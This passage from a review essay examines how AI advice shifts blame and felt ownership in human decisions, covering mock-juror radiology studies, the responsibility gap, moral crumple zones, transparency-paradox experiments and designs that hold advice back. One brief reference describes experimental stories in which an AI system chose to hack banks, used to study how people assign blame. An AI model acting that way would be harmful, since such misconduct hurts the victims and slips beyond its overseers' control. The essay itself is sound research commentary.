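| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who followed the AI's advice and gave a harmful, nonstandard dose therefore seemed more reasonable than one who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose, contrary to what the legal scholars expected.

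Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated this result, and the four American averages do come in the same order. But the effect of the AI's support was only 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size, and accepting nonstandard advice was no longer significantly better than rejecting it. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI in three years, but the researchers also worded the question differently and recruited through a different company, so the change may have nothing to do with attitudes.

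In radiology experiments, participants have given a verdict instead of a rating. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

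Bernstein thinks people expect AI to be almost perfect, so learning about its mistakes makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who disagrees with it. Telling participants the AI's error rates did reduce the number of verdicts against the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling them how often its "nothing found" results were wrong lowered the share of verdicts against the radiologist from a half to a third. Bernstein's explanation fits this case less well, because the radiologist had agreed with the AI. If the error rate was low, participants may have thought it was reasonable to rely on the AI. They may also have inferred that the bleeding was hard to see.

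A later experiment by the same group, in *Nature Health*, varied whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. In both cases, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist found no bleeding. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

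Participants weren't simply counting mistakes, since the radiologist who read the scan twice had missed the bleeding both times. They may have given credit for effort, or for forming a judgement before seeing the advice. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it had no version in which both readings came after the AI's result. It also doesn't show whether a second reading helps when the AI misses something, as AJMC (2026) notes.

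AI advice can therefore lower or raise the blame on a person, depending partly on whether it supported her mistaken decision. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The loan officer who feared a reprimand for approving a loan against the system's advice was probably right to worry. Longin and colleagues' finding fits this pattern less well, since readers held drivers less responsible for a crash if the drivers had an active assistant. One possible reason is that a driver may have only a moment to act on a warning, whereas a radiologist can look again.

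These were individual verdicts on short written cases. A real jury would hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury.

### A gap and a crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they could predict and control its behavior. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and the machine itself can't be held responsible. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that our usual ways of assigning responsibility will sometimes fail.

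The responsibility gap can remain even when an AI only advises and a person makes the final choice. Suppose the bank's model has learned to mark down firms that recently changed accountants, and its developers missed this despite testing it by every accepted method. The officer reads the file carefully, finds the recommendation plausible, and refuses a sound firm. She controlled the refusal, but she had no way of knowing what was wrong with the advice.

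In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the people protected are replaced by the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly by hand in confusing conditions, and much of the attention afterwards went to the pilots' errors.

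Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same case, because Matthias is concerned with who deserves blame and Elish with who gets it. Even if no one deserves blame for a refusal, people who want someone to answer for it may blame the officer whose name is on it.

One objection is that institutions and developers can already be held responsible. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers for defective products, even when they were not careless themselves. It seems fair to hold the bank responsible for its system's failures, including those nobody could have foreseen, because it chose a system that would sometimes fail unpredictably and it profits from the time saved. After the SCHUFA judgment, a company that only supplies the score can also have duties of its own.

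This is a strong answer to the practical problem. Matthias could reply that compensation differs from deserved blame, so the moral gap remains after the bank has paid. Elish could reply that a rule protects nobody if courts seldom use it. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for medical AI. That observation is now old, and Carro and Lagnado note that families have since sued the developers of two chatbots in American courts.

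Carro and Lagnado relate their results to the responsibility gap. When they added the AI's developer to the story, participants readily held the developer responsible, even where the AI had chosen to hack the banks. But this developer had either released the system after learning that it could attack banks or failed to run the security tests. The responsibility gap that Matthias describes arises when the developer did everything right. A new experiment could test whether people blame such a developer, but not whether the developer deserves blame.

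Experiments can better test Elish's claim, which is partly about how observers behave, but it is hard to decide how much blame is too much. The extra blame for humans in the hacking stories may be fair, since a person can understand why theft is wrong and refuse to take part. The Israeli dairy study comes closer to a test because most of the staff asked blamed an operator for following the policy the researchers had calculated to be best, though only five people took part.

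Most of the questionnaires also left out the institution. Longin and colleagues asked about the driver and the assistant, and Liu and Li asked about the reviewer and the AI, so participants could not blame the carmaker or the court. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, adding the developer reduced the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. People who rate only a loan officer and a scoring system may therefore assign the officer blame that they would otherwise have given to the bank.

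### What decision-makers expect

Observers held the driver and the legal reviewer less responsible when a system did more. People who work with AI, including the cadets and writers described earlier, have reported a similar change in themselves. These findings agree in direction, but the studies used different tasks and scales, so we can't compare them to learn whether a loan officer feels more or less responsible than an applicant thinks she is. The effect may also reverse in some settings, because *AI-Induced Human Responsibility* describes people assigning responsibility to the human team member even when they are that member.

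Doctors often expect to take the blame. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, one doctor imagined a psychiatrist trusting a machine's assessment of a patient who then died by suicide, and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." Others were less sure whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. These answers are about liability and don't show how responsible doctors feel.

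The mock jurors' judgments suggest that doctors are right to worry about overruling an AI system that turns out to be correct. Doctors seem to have less reason to worry about following a system that turns out to be wrong, because the jurors generally judged doctors who accepted harmful advice at least as favourably as those who rejected advice and caused harm. A doctor who knew this would have a reason to accept a recommendation she privately doubted.

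## Do explanations make a decision feel more or less one's own?

A doctor who doubts an AI system's recommendation can judge it better if she knows the reasons for it. Suppose the system points to a shadow on a scan as its reason. She might see that the shadow is an old scar and reject the advice for a reason of her own, or realize she had overlooked it, look again and change her mind. Many researchers and regulators have expected explanations to help people in this way to follow good advice and catch bad advice. *Critical Engagement*, an article on medical AI, notes that arguments for transparency in medicine typically concern what doctors owe their patients, but that transparency can also help practitioners improve their own work.

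Pierce and colleagues' three routes to psychological ownership (control, close knowledge and investment of the self) give no clear prediction about explanations. A loan officer who reads why the system recommends a refusal knows more about the case. But the explanation also spares her some of the work, such as weighing the applicant's debts against its order book. It could therefore strengthen her sense of ownership by adding to her knowledge and weaken it by reducing her investment, and the theory doesn't specify which effect is larger.

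### Three claims with one name

Researchers use the term "transparency paradox" for the claim that more information about an AI system's advice worsens the outcome it should improve, but they disagree about which outcome that is.

| Claim | What people do or feel when they get more information | What a study has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | They make worse decisions | Decisions against the right answers, with and without the information |
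| Reliance | They follow advice more readily, including wrong advice | Judgements before and after the advice |
| Ownership | They feel that the decision is less their own | Ratings by the people who decide |

Any of these claims can be true without the others. If the system is nearly always right, an officer who relies on it more will usually decide better. She could also follow the same recommendations she would have followed otherwise, but feel less that the decisions were hers. "Transparency" is ambiguous, because some researchers use it to mean the reasons for a recommendation and others use it to mean the system's record of accuracy.

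### A small drop in ownership

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about ownership on 557 undergraduates, mainly business students. Everyone read ten workplace scenarios, such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier, with the same AI recommendations. Half the students, chosen at random, also saw six to eight bullet points of reasons for each recommendation, while the others saw only a brief statement. After each scenario, students rated their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged these ratings and called the result perceived autonomy, but the statements cover several feelings that other researchers measure separately.

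| What the statements concern | The statements, in short |
|---|---|
| Psychological ownership | This would feel like my decision; it reflects my values |
| Sense of agency | I would control the outcome; I would feel independent |
| Felt responsibility | I would be personally responsible for the consequences |
| Role and authority | My professional judgement would matter; I have enough authority |

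The average was 3.73 with detailed reasons and 3.84 with brief advice, a small difference of 0.19 standard deviations. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one with brief advice would have the higher average about 55% of the time.

Margondai and colleagues call the effect "robust" but report no significance test for the overall difference. Their averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.20 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be close to zero. The results for individual scenarios are weaker. They describe ten scenarios but report tests on six, without explaining why. Ratings were lower with detailed reasons in all six, and the difference was significant in two, a risk assessment and a product development decision.

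It is also unclear whether the students decided anything. The abstract says they made decisions, but the description of the procedure mentions only that they read a situation, reviewed the recommendation and rated their autonomy. Most of the statements are also worded in terms of what the student "would" feel, which suggests an imagined decision. People may be poor at predicting how a decision will feel, and a student imagining a hiring decision doesn't have to meet the candidate or face a manager.

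At the end of the study, students answered general questions about working with AI. Their ratings of autonomy were 3.38 after detailed reasons and 3.37 after brief advice, and their ratings of responsibility didn't differ significantly either. Margondai and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce ownership of the decision at hand without changing people's wider attitudes. It is also possible that the effect didn't appear when the researchers measured it again. Fewer than 370 students seem to have answered, which is too few to rule out another drop of 0.19 standard deviations, so these ratings can't show which interpretation is right.

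The paper's boldest claims are that explanations increased autonomy for students with high openness to experience (a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination), that men lost twice as much autonomy as women, and that the effect disappeared by ages 23 to 25. Margondai and colleagues compared the effect across eleven characteristics of the students and scenarios. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 43%.

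They report no tests of the differences between these groups, but their figures are enough for rough ones. The contrast between students with high and low openness has a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for eleven comparisons. The increase among the more open students (0.06 points) could easily be due to chance, as could the difference between men and women. The effect was absent among students aged 23 to 25 but was 0.14 points among those 26 and over, slightly larger than among the youngest. The oldest group had only 35 members, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that experience protects people. These results give banks little reason to tailor explanations to their officers' personalities.

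### Why might reasons reduce ownership?

Margondai and colleagues suggest three mechanisms but measured none of them. One is anchoring, in which a list of good reasons makes it psychologically hard to depart from the recommendation. If so, people who see the reasons should make choices closer to the advice than people who don't, but the paper reports no data on people's choices.

Detailed reasons may also suggest that the AI has finished the analysis and the person only has to approve it. The researchers advise designers to present reasons as "considerations" and not as "conclusions", which would be a good way to test this mechanism. If it is correct, changing the wording alone should reduce the loss of ownership.

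Finally, they suggest that eight bullet points make a decision seem too complicated for the person to judge alone. If so, the drop should be largest when the decision is already complicated. In the experiment, it was 0.09 points in complex scenarios and 0.105 in routine ones, which counts slightly against the suggestion.

A simpler explanation is that the reasons left the students less to do. A student who reads only "hire candidate B" can imagine comparing the candidates herself, but one who reads eight points in B's favour has been given the comparison. Her lower rating would then accurately reflect her smaller contribution. The detailed advice was also much longer, and its length alone might explain the effect. A third group, given equally long text without reasons, would have shown whether length or reasons mattered.

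### A model of draining autonomy

A companion paper, *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026), models mental overload mathematically. It compares autonomy, the feeling of control over one's decisions, to the charge in a battery. In the model, processing information drains the charge, motivation restores it, and lapses of attention make it fluctuate. A person whose charge falls below a threshold stops engaging with the system. People with more working memory have a lower threshold, so they stay engaged longer.

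The model writes the change in autonomy, A, over a very short time as

dA = μ(I) A dt + σ A dW

where dW is a random shock and σ sets the size of the shocks. The drift, μ, is the average rate at which autonomy grows or shrinks, and it depends on the amount of explanation, I:

μ(I) = μ0 − βI − γI²

Here μ0 is the rate of recharging with no explanation, β is the fixed amount by which each unit of information lowers that rate, and γ sets a further reduction that grows faster as information accumulates. Average autonomy after time t is its starting value multiplied by e^(μt).

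The table uses invented values, μ0 = 0.1, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, and a starting autonomy of 1.

| Amount of explanation, I | Drift, μ(I) | Average autonomy after 5 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.09 | 0.65 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.37 |

With these values, autonomy grows when I is below 0.5 and shrinks when it is above. Margondai and Mouloua use different settings (μ0 = 0.10, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.01), so their turning point is 1.53 on a scale from 0 to 5.

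They ran 5,000 simulations for each condition and report that the results confirmed all five of the model's predictions. But the simulated "users" followed the model's equations, so the agreement shows only that the researchers solved those equations correctly. They have not fitted the model to data from people, although they say an experiment is under way. By putting minus signs in the formula for the drift, they assume that explanations reduce autonomy, which is the claim in dispute. The formula also considers only the amount of information, so a clear reason that settles the matter reduces autonomy as much as a confusing one of the same size.

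One of the five predictions is that people's levels of autonomy will become more and more different over time. This doesn't follow from the model. With a starting autonomy of 1, the variance is

e^(2μt) × (e^(σ²t) − 1)

Over a long time, the variance of autonomy behaves like e^((2μ + σ²)t), so it shrinks towards zero whenever 2μ + σ² is negative. With Margondai and Mouloua's settings and a high level of explanation (I = 4), μ is −0.26 and σ² is 0.04, so 2μ + σ² is −0.48. The variance rises to about 0.029 after two units of time, which they equate with 20 minutes, and falls to about 0.003 after ten units. It falls because everyone's autonomy approaches zero, which leaves little room for people to differ. The variance of the logarithm of autonomy always grows in the model, so the prediction could be corrected by restating it in terms of the logarithm. The researchers report that variance rose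 throughout their simulations, perhaps because they ran that test at a low level of explanation.

Some of the published results also conflict with the equations. For I = 4, the paper gives an average autonomy of 0.45 after ten units of time, but the formula gives 0.07. Freezing people's autonomy when they disengage can't explain the gap, because the threshold in these simulations is 0.5 and freezing would keep the average from falling below that. The paper also reports that decisions are best when I is 2, but its formula for decision quality peaks at about 3.5 with the stated settings. Its advice to designers to provide a moderate amount of explanation therefore needs better support.

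The literature cited for that advice also needs checking. Margondai and Mouloua credit a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with finding that people do best with moderate transparency. In another paper, Margondai and colleagues credit that finding to a 2025 study by Ngo and colleagues, and cite the 2021 study as evidence that explanations can leave people as reliant on AI as before, or more so. Anyone repeating either version would need to consult the original studies first.

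The students' existing ratings could provide a modest test of the model. If explanations gradually deplete autonomy, the gap between the groups should widen from the first scenario to the tenth. Students saw the scenarios in random order and gave ratings after each, so the researchers could compare early ratings with late ones. A gap as large after the first scenario as after the tenth would favour anchoring or authority over depletion.

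### Changing right answers to wrong ones

Explanations might change what people do even if they hardly change how decisions feel. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied this by counting two kinds of changed judgement. In a positive consultation, someone changes a wrong judgement to a right one after correct advice, as when a loan officer who was going to refuse a sound firm approves it on the system's advice. In a negative consultation, someone changes a right judgement to a wrong one after incorrect advice, as when the officer was going to approve the firm but refuses it on the system's advice. Counting both avoids a weakness of override rates, which don't record what the person thought before seeing the recommendation.

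In the experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI system. For 102 of them, the system also showed how the car's features had contributed to its estimate. The original system was right 98% of the time, which left too few errors to study, so the researchers altered some of the data it received until it was right only half the time. Participants received no feedback on their answers. Afterward, they rated how well they understood the system's reasoning (perceived transparency), how competent they thought it was, and how much the results were due to it.

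Participants changed an average of 0.60 wrong answers to right ones (positive consultations) and 1.00 right answers to wrong ones (negative consultations), so the advice lowered their scores by about 0.4 correct answers out of twelve. The researchers then modeled how perceived transparency related to negative consultations. In the table, a positive number means that people who found the system clearer changed more right answers to wrong ones.

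| Route from perceived transparency to negative consultations | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

Among people who trusted the system equally and assigned it equal responsibility, those who found its reasoning clearer were misled less often. But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to trust the system more and assign it more responsibility, both of which were associated with being misled more often. These indirect associations outweighed the direct one, so overall, people who found the reasoning clearer were misled more often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people scrutinise advice but also make them readier to defer to it.

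This account is plausible, but the experiment gives limited support for its causal claims. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured trust, responsibility and perceived transparency, all after participants had finished the task, so the order of causes in the model is an assumption. Someone who had abandoned four of her own answers for the AI's could truthfully report afterwards that the results were "largely due to the AI's estimation", which is close to the wording of one question. In that case, following the advice would have caused the rating. The questions are also about credit and causes, so they don't establish that participants felt less answerable for their mistakes.

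The simple comparison between people with and without explanations gives much less striking results than the model. Receiving explanations had a correlation of 0.105 with negative consultations, or about 0.3 more of them in twelve tasks, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Its correlations with trust and with responsibility assigned to the AI were also about 0.1 and just as uncertain. The experiment shows that people who find a system transparent also tend to trust and credit it, but it doesn't clearly show that adding explanations misleads them.

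Matschak and colleagues also argue that transparency promotes bad changes of mind (negative consultations) more than good ones (positive consultations), because its indirect effects through trust and responsibility were significant only for negative consultations. But the estimated total effects were almost identical, at 0.174 for positive consultations and 0.173 for negative ones. People who found the system clearer seem to have followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

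### Explanations that restored some control

A 2026 preprint, *Aligning Minds and Machines*, reports that explanations had the opposite effect on felt control. Participants in a simulated self-driving car either controlled it themselves or had help from the AI, and some received explanations of the AI's choices. The explanations were "proximal", "distal" or both, which presumably means they gave the immediate reason for a manoeuvre, its wider purpose, or both. The researchers asked participants how much control they felt and also measured intentional binding.

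Participants reported less control over an automated car than people who controlled the car themselves, and explanations closed only part of this gap. Combined explanations helped most. Explanations helped less when the car did something other than what participants had said they wanted. This makes sense, since knowing why the car did something doesn't give control to a person who wanted it to do something else.

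The result is hard to compare with the students' ratings because the situations differ. In the car, the AI chose what to do, and an explanation could make its behaviour easier to follow and predict. In the workplace scenarios, the choice was supposedly the student's, and the explanation supplied reasoning she might have done herself. Similarly, an employee may feel more involved when her manager gives reasons for a decision, but if she had been about to make that decision herself, hearing the same reasons could make her feel that somebody else had already made it.

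### When explanations make wrong advice convincing

Some research on transparency concerns a system's accuracy, not its reasons. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) varied whether people knew how accurate an AI system was. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, more than 600 participants looked for cancer in simulated mammograms after brief training. Most had help from a system that sometimes marked suspicious areas. The system was right on 33%, 66% or 83% of trials, depending on the group, and only some groups knew the figure.

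Participants who knew the system's accuracy figure were worse at telling images with cancer from images without it. They raised more false alarms when the system was right on 33% or 66% of trials, but knowing the figure had no detectable effect on how many cancers they missed. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to overreliance, which is a little odd as an explanation for the least accurate system, because someone who knows that a system is usually wrong has good reason to ignore it. Participants who knew the figure were also generally more inclined to answer "cancer", so the disclosure may have made them more cautious about missing a tumour. Either way, the experiment is evidence against assuming that an accuracy figure will help people use advice well. It doesn't address whether they should see the system's reasons, or whether the decision feels like their own.

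Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, compared AI advice with and without reasons. In their study, 257 Chinese medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. In each case, a student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Students earned more when they gave more points to the correct diagnosis. Some students saw only a recommendation, such as appendicitis, and others also saw the symptoms and test results that supported it. The model was right in 73% of cases.

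Khanna and colleagues report that explanations raised the average probability students gave to the correct diagnosis by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points in its abstract, but its main table agrees with the larger figures. That version also breaks the results down by whether the student's first diagnosis was correct.

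| First diagnosis | AI's advice | Before advice | After advice alone | After advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

In the second and third rows, explanations made students more likely to switch from a wrong diagnosis to a right one (a positive consultation) and from a right one to a wrong one (a negative consultation), by about 14 points for each kind of switch. Among students who had started with the right diagnosis, wrong advice alone lowered accuracy from about 80% to 36%, and adding an explanation lowered it to 21%.

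Khanna and colleagues estimate how accurate the students believed the AI to be from the accuracy that would justify the change in their probabilities. When the AI was right, students behaved as if its accuracy were 84% without explanations and 88% with them. When it was wrong, the figures were 76% and 79%. Students therefore trusted the AI too much even without explanations, and explanations added three or four percentage points whether the advice was good or bad. The researchers think this happens because AI systems produce equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong recommendations, so the reasons don't help students tell them apart.

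Students still did 3.3 points better overall with explanations, because the AI was usually right. If the gains and losses stayed the same, explanations would improve average accuracy with any system that was right more than about 44% of the time. This is a weak form of the paradox about accuracy, since explanations do harm only when the AI is wrong. That harm could still matter a great deal if those errors are dangerous.

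*AI Transparency Paradox* states in its introduction that the harm was greatest, at 14.4 points, among students who were uncertain, but its results give that figure for students whose first diagnosis was right. This matters for ownership because these students had reached a correct view by themselves before the AI led them to abandon it, so having their own view gave them limited protection.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found less favourable results in a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy compared with no explanation, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. The sample was less than half the size of Khanna's, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the two results may not conflict.

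Expertise may account for part of the variation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a language model's explanations in the diagnosis of skin conditions. Lay users became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, while experienced primary care physicians benefited in both cases. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author said that the people with most to gain from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded that experts were as prone to automation bias as novices, but a physician looking at a picture of the skin can check each stated reason against it, which even an experienced pilot cannot do while attending to another instrument.

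### Can hidden reasons be more persuasive?

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, use "paradox" for nearly the opposite claim about reliance. In their theoretical model, advice can be more persuasive when the system hides its reasons. A person and an AI may disagree because the AI noticed something the person missed, or because they interpret the same facts differently. In the model, people give way more readily in the first case, because they can admit an oversight without admitting that their judgement is worse.

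Suppose the loan officer refuses any applicant whose chance of default she puts above 20%. She would approve a particular firm, but the system recommends refusing it. If she learns that the system found a missed payment she overlooked, she revises her estimate to 30% and refuses. If she learns that it used the same accounts she did and only estimated a higher risk, she revises her estimate to 15% and approves. If the system gives no reasons and she thinks the two situations are equally likely, she averages the estimates to 22.5% and refuses in both.

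Giving reasons therefore reduces the influence of bad advice in this model, because the decision-maker can see when the system is only offering a different opinion. The model assumes that she is rational and can tell which kind of disagreement she faces. The medical students often could not, because a fluent list of symptoms makes a different reading of the case look like a discovery. Li and colleagues conclude that hiding reasons can improve decisions in particular circumstances, such as when people reject good advice to appear competent. It can also lead people to collect more evidence themselves, because the system cites none for them to inspect. An officer who phones the applicant because the system gives no reasons has put more work into the decision, and might feel more strongly that it is hers.

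### What would reconcile the results?

The findings on reliance and accuracy are fairly easy to reconcile. Explanations give people something to check, but they also make advice more convincing. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the reader can check the reasons against anything. Physicians looking at a skin condition can, and lay users mostly can't. The medical students knew enough to reach the right diagnosis, but apparently not enough to stick with it after reading a well-written argument for the wrong one.

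The conflicting findings on ownership and felt control are harder to reconcile, because they come from two studies that differ in almost every respect. The effect of explanations may depend on the system's role. They might restore some control when the system decides, by making its behaviour intelligible, but reduce ownership when the person decides, by replacing some of her thinking. However, the car experiment measured felt control during a simulated drive, while the students rated a mixture of feelings about decisions they had only imagined. The studies could disagree because of these different measures, even if explanations had the same effect in both.

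An experiment could separate these possibilities by having loan officers work through realistic files. The system would recommend a decision on some files and make the decision on others. The officers would see no reasons, a full set of reasons, or an equally long description of the bank's lending products. On half the files, they would record their own judgement before seeing anything from the system. After each file, they would rate separately how much control, ownership and responsibility they felt.

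If length alone lowers ownership, the description of lending products should lower it as much as the reasons do. If reasons lower ownership by replacing the officer's thinking, they should do so mainly on files where she has not yet formed a view. If the effect depends on the system's role, reasons should raise her sense of control on files the system decides and lower her ownership on files where it only advises.

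The files should also include wrong recommendations. Margondai and colleagues measured feelings and Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy, but neither study measured both, so neither can show whether officers who lose some ownership also become easier to mislead. If they do, a bank could treat lower ownership ratings as a warning that its officers have stopped checking. Otherwise, the lower ratings may simply reflect that a good explanation saved the officers some work, which would be a weak reason to withhold the explanation.

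Margondai and colleagues go further and argue that their results challenge blanket requirements for transparency. But a drop of 0.11 on a five-point scale is a weak reason to give up the other uses of an explanation. The officer has to tell refused applicants why the bank refused them, and an auditor has to find out whether the reason was lawful. Neither can do so from a recommendation without an explanation, even if the officer feels strongly that the decision was her own.

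## How can an AI system advise and leave the decision with the person?

Besides changing the explanations that come with advice, designers can choose when a person sees the advice and whether it includes a recommendation.

### Holding advice back

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three ways of holding back advice. They called these cognitive forcing functions, features that push people to think before accepting a suggestion. Participants saw pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it misread the picture on a quarter of the questions.

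In one version, participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer, so they would notice if the system disagreed with them. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, which gave them time to form a guess. In a third, they had to click a button to see it, which let them decide whether they wanted help. The table gives averages for 199 people. Its third row follows from the first two, because the system was wrong on one question in four.

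| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found it when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Holding advice back made people better at resisting wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Their overall results didn't improve, apparently because they also missed more good suggestions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same drawback. Based on these figures, holding advice back would lower accuracy if the system were wrong on fewer than about one question in five, although the five-point loss behind that estimate could be due to chance.

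The results for the three versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which is best. Participants rated trust, difficulty and complexity, but not ownership. The versions differed in when people saw the explanation, not in how much of it they saw. The experiment is therefore poor support for the claim that people do best with moderate transparency, which Margondai and Mouloua attribute to it.

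Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which such methods may have made automation bias worse. When made to pause, people may just wait instead of thinking.

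### Asking for a judgement first

Of the three methods, asking people to answer first has an extra advantage for a bank, because it gives auditors a record of unaided judgements that they would otherwise lack.

People who make their own judgement first are still influenced by advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images both independently and with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway to the advice (a weight of 0.51), which can be sensible when the adviser is good. They gave the advice more weight under time pressure.

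People can also hold on to a first judgement too firmly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it correctly disagreed with their initial choice, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it wrongly disagreed. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment gave up correct diagnoses much more readily, so how far a first judgement protects people from wrong advice seems to vary with the task and the adviser.

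Berger and colleagues propose hiding the AI's advice from people. One person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing people who had worked without AI. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people advice, and the pooled difference was 4.45 percentage points.

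By their figures, most of the gain comes from cases in which the AI correctly disagrees with the first person, which are about 210 in every 1,000. The second person sides with the AI in about 149 of these (71%), whereas people who receive its advice switch to its answer in about 71. The AI wrongly disagrees in about 130 cases. The second person rejects its answer in about 61 of these, while people who receive advice do so in about 104. Compared with giving advice, the method therefore gains about 78 right answers and loses about 43.

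In the datasets, 22% to 49% of decisions needed a tie-breaker, so the bank would have to pay for a second officer in many cases. The first officer also loses her final say. The method is in effect a majority vote among two people and a machine, though Berger and colleagues emphasise that a human approves every final choice. If the first officer wants to approve a loan and the system does not, her colleague decides. When she and the system agree, she has reached the decision without its influence, so she has a better claim to it than to most advised decisions. The datasets contain no ratings of ownership, so we don't know whether officers would feel the difference.

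### Advice on request

A button that reveals advice lets a person choose whether to see it, but knowing that it is available may change how she decides. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants with access to the AI almost stopped answering "I don't know", whether they had to request the advice or saw it automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident.

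The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the advice was deliberately wrong. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for professional decisions, where admitting ignorance often leads to a useful next step. An officer who can't judge a file may ask the applicant for more accounts, but she may skip this if the system always has an answer. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, people sought and followed the advice less and admitted ignorance more often, though still much less often than without AI. The bonus in Shaw and Nave's experiment also reduced the problem without removing it.

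### Evidence and options without a verdict

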